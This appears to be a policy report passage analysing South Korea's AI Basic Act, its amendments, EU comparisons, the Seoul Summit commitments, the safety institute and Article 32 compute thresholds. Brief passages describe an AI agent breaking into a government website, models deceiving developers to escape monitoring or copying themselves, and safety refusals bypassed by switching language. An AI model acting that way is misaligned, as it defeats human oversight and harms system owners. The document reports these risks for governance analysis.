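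Civil-society groups think the law requires too little, and their concerns are clearest in public services. A report by the Korean digital-rights group Jinbonet, published by APC (2025), an international network of such groups, examines AI that monitors older people's health and looks for welfare fraud. It raises privacy and consent problems and calls for proper regulation. A person whom such software wrongly flags for fraud has as little redress under the Act as a rejected job applicant.

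Kim Kyung-man, then the ministry's director general for AI policy, defended the Act in January as an attempt to "establish minimal norms" in line with the minimum supported in international discussions. He called it a benchmark for moving forward globally and denied that it was regulation. This may reassure companies, but it is a poor reply to the civil-society groups, who ask why the minimum includes so little for people harmed by AI.

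Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025) that the Act's regulatory side is largely symbolic, citing the small fines, the pause in enforcement and the ministry's decision not to add any areas to the list for high-impact AI. Min also complained that the thresholds for appointing a domestic representative exempt all but the largest foreign companies. This is wrong, because a company that meets any one threshold must appoint a representative, and the AI revenue threshold is low.

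Min was writing about the draft Decree, but the ministry's announcement in January 2026 strengthened the case. According to Digital Today, the criteria for high-impact AI leave out systems where a person takes part in the final decision, on the ground that people can then control them. If the ministry applies this literally, an employer could take its hiring software out of the category by having a recruiter approve the shortlist.

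Still, calling the Act "symbolic" goes too far, because its duties are law, hundreds of companies have asked how to meet them, and the ministry could start enforcing them without a new vote in the Assembly. Min expects the real oversight of AI to come from the privacy regulator, which is plausible for personal data. But privacy law does little about an unlabelled fake of an invented person or a hospital AI tool that gives bad advice.

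### Compared with the EU

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Several, including some forms of social scoring |
| Main categories | High-impact AI, generative AI, very large models | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, minimal risk; separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Who has duties | Companies that develop AI or offer it to others | Also organisations that use AI in their work |
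| Largest fine | 30 million won | 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Dates | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines paused for at least a year | Bans since February 2025; high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 |

The 7% figure that Choi contrasts with the Korean maximum applies to practices banned by the EU's law; other breaches carry lower limits. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, 7% would be 70 billion won, more than 2,000 times the Korean maximum.

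A package of amendments completed in the summer of 2026 postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (송, 2026, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). 송 also cites an estimate that complying costs €29,300 a year per system. The Korean duties are lighter and should cost less, but the largest possible fine in South Korea is below €20,000, so a company that considers only money may decide not to comply.

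The delay has encouraged people to describe South Korea as the first country with such a law. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the Act the world's first comprehensive national framework. That is true only if "national" excludes the EU, which adopted its law earlier and began to apply its bans a year before the Korean Act took effect. But South Korea's duties for high-risk uses began almost two years before the EU's will, though there has been hardly any enforcement so far.

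The EU already divides labelling duties much as Ahn's bill would. The company that provides a generative system must mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, and anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose it. The second duty can apply to the advertiser with the fake doctor, who has no labelling duty under the Korean Act.

### The revision

The Assembly first amended the Act at the end of December 2025, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes among the changes. Some provisions came into force in January 2026 and the rest on 21 July. Since then, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and the state has had to support people who find AI hard to use, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

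The ministry's draft rules of May 2026 defined those people broadly, including jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break and employees of small companies outside the capital region (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The ministry reasoned that people who can't afford the most capable AI services may fall behind those who can.

These amendments did little to regulate companies. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which translates the country's statutes, lists all three new articles in the chapter on industry. They cover research institutes and help with the cost of using AI. An amendment passed in October 2026 also promotes the industry. It requires state-funded projects that build training data to share the data through AI Hub, a public data portal, according to *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026).

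The ministry gave the harder questions to a study group of 50 people, which it set up in late March 2026, only two months after the Act took effect. The group has three divisions, for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller drafting group, which includes the division heads, began turning the discussions into legal text, article by article. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that the drafters may write two or more versions of an article where the divisions disagree sharply. This would make the disagreements clear, but the ministry would have to choose between industry's version and civil society's.

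The drafting group is also considering the bills already before the Assembly and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 alone. One, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would require operators to decide in advance what an agent is allowed to do and to manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. For example, an agent that plans trips might be allowed to search for flights but not to pay for them. The bill deals more with preventing accidents than with the gap in redress, which also affects AI that acts on its own, as 김 reported.

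A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the small left-wing Progressive Party would extend the category of high-impact AI to systems that strongly influence how employers assign jobs and tasks and manage staff. The current list includes hiring but not the management of workers once hired, although software that decides a courier's shifts can matter as much to the courier as software that screens job applications.

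The ministry also has a rival in the Korea Media Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and online services. In September 2026, the commission announced that it would seek a separate law to protect users of AI services. 박 (2026) reports in *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진…이용거부권·설명요구권 보장* that the law would include rights to refuse AI and to demand an explanation. These rights would fill a gap in the Act, but the law would also give companies a second regulator and perhaps a second definition of a user.

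On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles that make the commission's plan harder to carry out. Under these principles, ministries should amend the Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' current duties before adding more. The committee had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

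The principles allow new laws for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, and possibly for data centres. They also call for fast legislation when the misuse of AI poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. The media commission could try to use this exception. It would probably have to show why an amendment to the Act could not create the same rights, which would be difficult because Article 3 already recognises the principle of a meaningful explanation.

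The ministry had planned to pursue its own changes in the fourth quarter of 2026, after consulting other authorities. It does not appear to have sent a bill to the Assembly by early December, so the first year of the grace period will probably end with Article 31 and the rules on fines unchanged.

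## The safety of the most capable models

Article 32 of the Act covers very large models. Its duties depend on how a company made a model, whereas the high-impact AI category depends on what people use a system for. Governments discussed very large models at length at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, seven months before the Act passed.

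The summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. The ministry played its main part on the second day, when Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, chaired a meeting of ministers in Seoul.

### The four Seoul texts

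| Text | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; support for AI safety institutes |
| Statement of Intent on AI Safety Science, 21 May | The same leaders | Joint research and testing; an ambition to build a network of institutes |
| Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Examples of severe risks; a plan to identify thresholds for them |
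| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies at first | Published risk thresholds; no development or deployment above them |

The three government texts are not binding. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them in full. The Ministerial Statement is the most specific about danger and describes two kinds of severe risk. One is a model that gives non-state groups real help with chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the 27 countries.

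The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement of its kind. But the Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the UK and the United States declined to sign it.

The fourth text is a set of promises by companies, which the two host governments announced. The first signatories included Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Korean companies Naver and Samsung, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Others had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. The central promise, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, was that each company would publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable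 and the steps it would take to stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit.

Many companies did not publish safety frameworks. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, including Naver but not Samsung.

Publishing a framework also does not ensure safety, because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company with lax thresholds can keep its word and still release something dangerous. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it had kept them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, which is the best argument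 for putting such duties into law.

### The Korea AI Safety Institute

South Korea made its plan for a safety institute official at the summit, according to 유, 노 and colleagues at the Software Policy & Research Institute. The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of ETRI in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security, and the ministry planned for a staff of about 30. Article 12 of the Act, which passed a month later, gave the institute a legal basis by allowing the science minister to operate it.

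The institute is not independent, because ETRI answers to the ministry. The ministry's conflict of interest therefore extends to the body best placed to find fault with Korean models. This is not unusual, since the UK's institute is part of the department that promotes the British technology industry. Requiring the institute to publish its test results, including embarrassing ones, would help more than moving it to another ministry.

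Some of the institute's work is for Korean companies that sell abroad. For example, its guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models translates and summarises the code, with a warning that the guide is neither an official translation nor any institution's formal position.

The institute also belongs to the international network that the leaders proposed in Seoul. South Korea was one of the network's ten founding members, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025, members jointly tested AI agents in several languages, including Korean. A small national institute can probably contribute most through this kind of testing, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean, and developers in California may not notice the problem.

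Little money is available for this work. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports the ministry's figures for its planned 2027 budget, obtained by Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee. All AI safety and trust work, from testing models to dealing with deepfakes, would receive 27.4 billion won (about $20 million), or 0.3% of the ministry's budget. Models, computing and data would receive 6.149 trillion won, 224 times as much, up from 36 times in 2024.

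The comparison exaggerates the neglect a little, because chips are expensive and one purchase of processors accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without that purchase, the ratio is still about 84 to 1. Safety spending would grow by 36%, compared with 116% for performance and infrastructure.

Three weeks before these figures came out, Bae had rejected calls to slow AI down. The minister argued that a country still catching up does not have a leading country's freedom to adjust its speed. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026) quotes Bae as wanting to press the accelerator boldly while having brakes that work. The argument about speed is reasonable for a country whose best model is well behind the American ones, but it does not explain why safety should get so small a share of the money.

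### Which models Article 32 covers

The Enforcement Decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them, according to ZDNet Korea, a technology news site:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's life, physical safety and basic rights.

The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through to use. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of both to the science minister.

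The first condition is the easiest to check. When the ministry published its drafts in September 2025, they allowed companies to work out training compute from theory, from statistics or from hardware logs, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes. The usual theoretical estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly short words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters.

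A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. A model with one trillion parameters trained on the same text needs 1.2 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. Its developer would then have no duties under Article 32, despite the model's trillion parameters.

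The hardware method gives a rough idea of when a Korean model might qualify. Each team left in the ministry's foundation model contest can use about 1,000 B200 processors for six months. A B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run, 1,000 of them would do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months, a seventh of the threshold. The state's chips alone would therefore not bring a team under Article 32, though the teams also have other computers.

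The frontier programme, by contrast, could pass 10^26 floating-point operations in a little over four months, even if its 10,000 newer processors were no faster than B200s. The first Korean developer with duties under Article 32 may therefore be a company in which the state holds shares.

Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in South Korea or abroad met the standard, though the government expected some to do so later. The claim is doubtful on compute, because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether any model met the other two conditions. The ministry does not appear to have said since then that the standard covers any particular model, although the leading American models have become much more capable.

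### What the ministry wants companies to report

In the summer of 2026 the ministry consulted on a notice that would turn Article 32 into detailed, binding rules. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to wait. It pointed out that the ministry's study group was expected to consider whether the compute threshold still makes sense, so companies might build procedures for rules that would soon change. The complaint about timing is fair, but the duty has been in force since January, and without detailed rules companies have to guess how to fulfil it.

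BSA also objected to how the draft treats companies that modify someone else's model. All training-related computing counts towards the threshold, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A company whose "substantial change" takes a model over the threshold must fulfil every duty under Article 32.

Suppose a developer stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds 2 × 10^24 to adapt the model for medical advice, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The customer must then assess risks from the original training, about which it knows almost nothing, while the original developer has no duties. The draft lets companies exclude computing that did not substantially contribute to better performance, but BSA noted that it does not define a substantial contribution or a substantial change.

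BSA would limit the customer's duties to the risks its own changes create. This is fairer to the customer, but it leaves nobody to assess the other 98% of the training. A better rule would also require the original developer to hand over its test results and disclose its model's known limits once a customer's changes bring it under Article 32.

BSA also wanted the duty to apply to models, not to the systems that companies build from them. Hundreds of products can run on one language model, and assessing its training separately for each would be wasteful. However, the Decree's third condition concerns effects on people, which depend partly on the product. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with access to a power company's controls. The ministry could ask the developer for one assessment of the model and a shorter one for each way it offers the model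 to customers.

The dispute over incident reporting matters more. Under the draft, an operator must notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. It must report on its first response within 7 days of that notice, and on the cause, the damage and its plans to prevent a repeat within 15 days of the notice. The earlier 2025 draft allowed seven days to report a serious incident.

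| | Models covered | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, plus two other conditions | 24 hours (draft) |
| European Union | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can designate others | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Above 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
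| New York, from 2027 | Frontier models of large developers | 72 hours |

BSA says the 24-hour and 15-day limits are both too short, and warns that they would take engineers away from fixing the problem. It is right about the final report, since finding out why a model misbehaved can take months. But a company can send a brief first notice within a day, provided the ministry accepts that some of it will turn out to be wrong.

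The definition of an incident is also very broad. It includes any case in which an AI failure actually harms basic rights, which in the Korean constitution range from privacy to the choice of an occupation. BSA fears that companies would have to report trivial errors, or would look for fewer risks so that they have fewer to report. It proposes counting only concrete and serious harm, such as death, serious injury or major damage to property.

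Limiting reports to BSA's list of harms would leave out some of the most useful warnings. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, ZDNet Korea reports. A regulator needs to know about such an intrusion even if it injures nobody and destroys nothing. Australia has since announced plans for mandatory incident reports and independent evaluations. California's law, which BSA cites as an example to follow, covers some cases without any injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely. The ministry could adopt BSA's list and add unauthorised access and loss of control.

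For now, companies face little pressure to comply. As with labelling, they can be fined only for ignoring an order, and the grace period still applies. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 31 million B200 hours. Even at a cheap $2 an hour, that would cost more than $60 million, about 3,000 times the largest fine.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

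Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against chip records. Tests of what a model can do come later and depend on the skill of the testers. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs that large.

The Korean figure matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's figure is a tenth of that. The model with 200 billion parameters in the example above would be presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but would have no duties under Korea's Article 32.

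The threshold can miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. DeepSeek's V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, matched leading American models on many tests. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the Korean threshold. A model can also gain abilities after training, when a company gives it tools or lets it work on a problem for longer.

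ITIF lists compute thresholds among the Act's blunt obligations and would prefer oversight based on performance. This criticism is only half right, because the Korean rule's other two conditions let the ministry exclude a huge model that threatens nobody. But the ministry cannot include a small model that is dangerous, so the rule can easily cover too little. The condition about the most advanced technology adds to this problem, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when its technology may no longer be the most advanced.

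A bill that Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced on 3 August 2026 would fill part of this gap. 안 reports that it would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The bill's sponsors argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI. They seem to overlook Article 32, though that article does not let the state designate models.

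Such a power would work best alongside the compute threshold. Developers above 10^26 would know in advance to prepare, and the state could add smaller models when tests gave it a reason to. Without clear criteria, though, the state could use designation to keep out foreign competitors or exempt a favoured domestic company. It would also need people able to test models for dangerous abilities, which would depend on the safety institute and its share of the 27.4 billion won.

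### The superintelligence task force

On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee decided to set up seven task forces, including one on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The superintelligence task force reports directly to Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, and has until June 2027 to find ten tasks that would strengthen the national AI action plan, according to 김. Another task force has until March to prepare a system for checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres.

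The committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT issued the action plan in February 2026. It has 12 strategic areas, including computing, talent, culture and defence. None has safety in its title, although the areas on regulation and on the global AI initiative could cover it.

A target of ten tasks is odd, because the task force could easily find that many, and one good rule on when to stop training a dangerous model would be more useful than nine new research programmes. The timing is also awkward, because the ministry expects to choose the recipients of the frontier money in February 2027, four months before the task force is due to finish. The ministry could still attach safety conditions to those investments, such as testing by the Korea AI Safety Institute before release, without waiting for the task force or a change in the Act.
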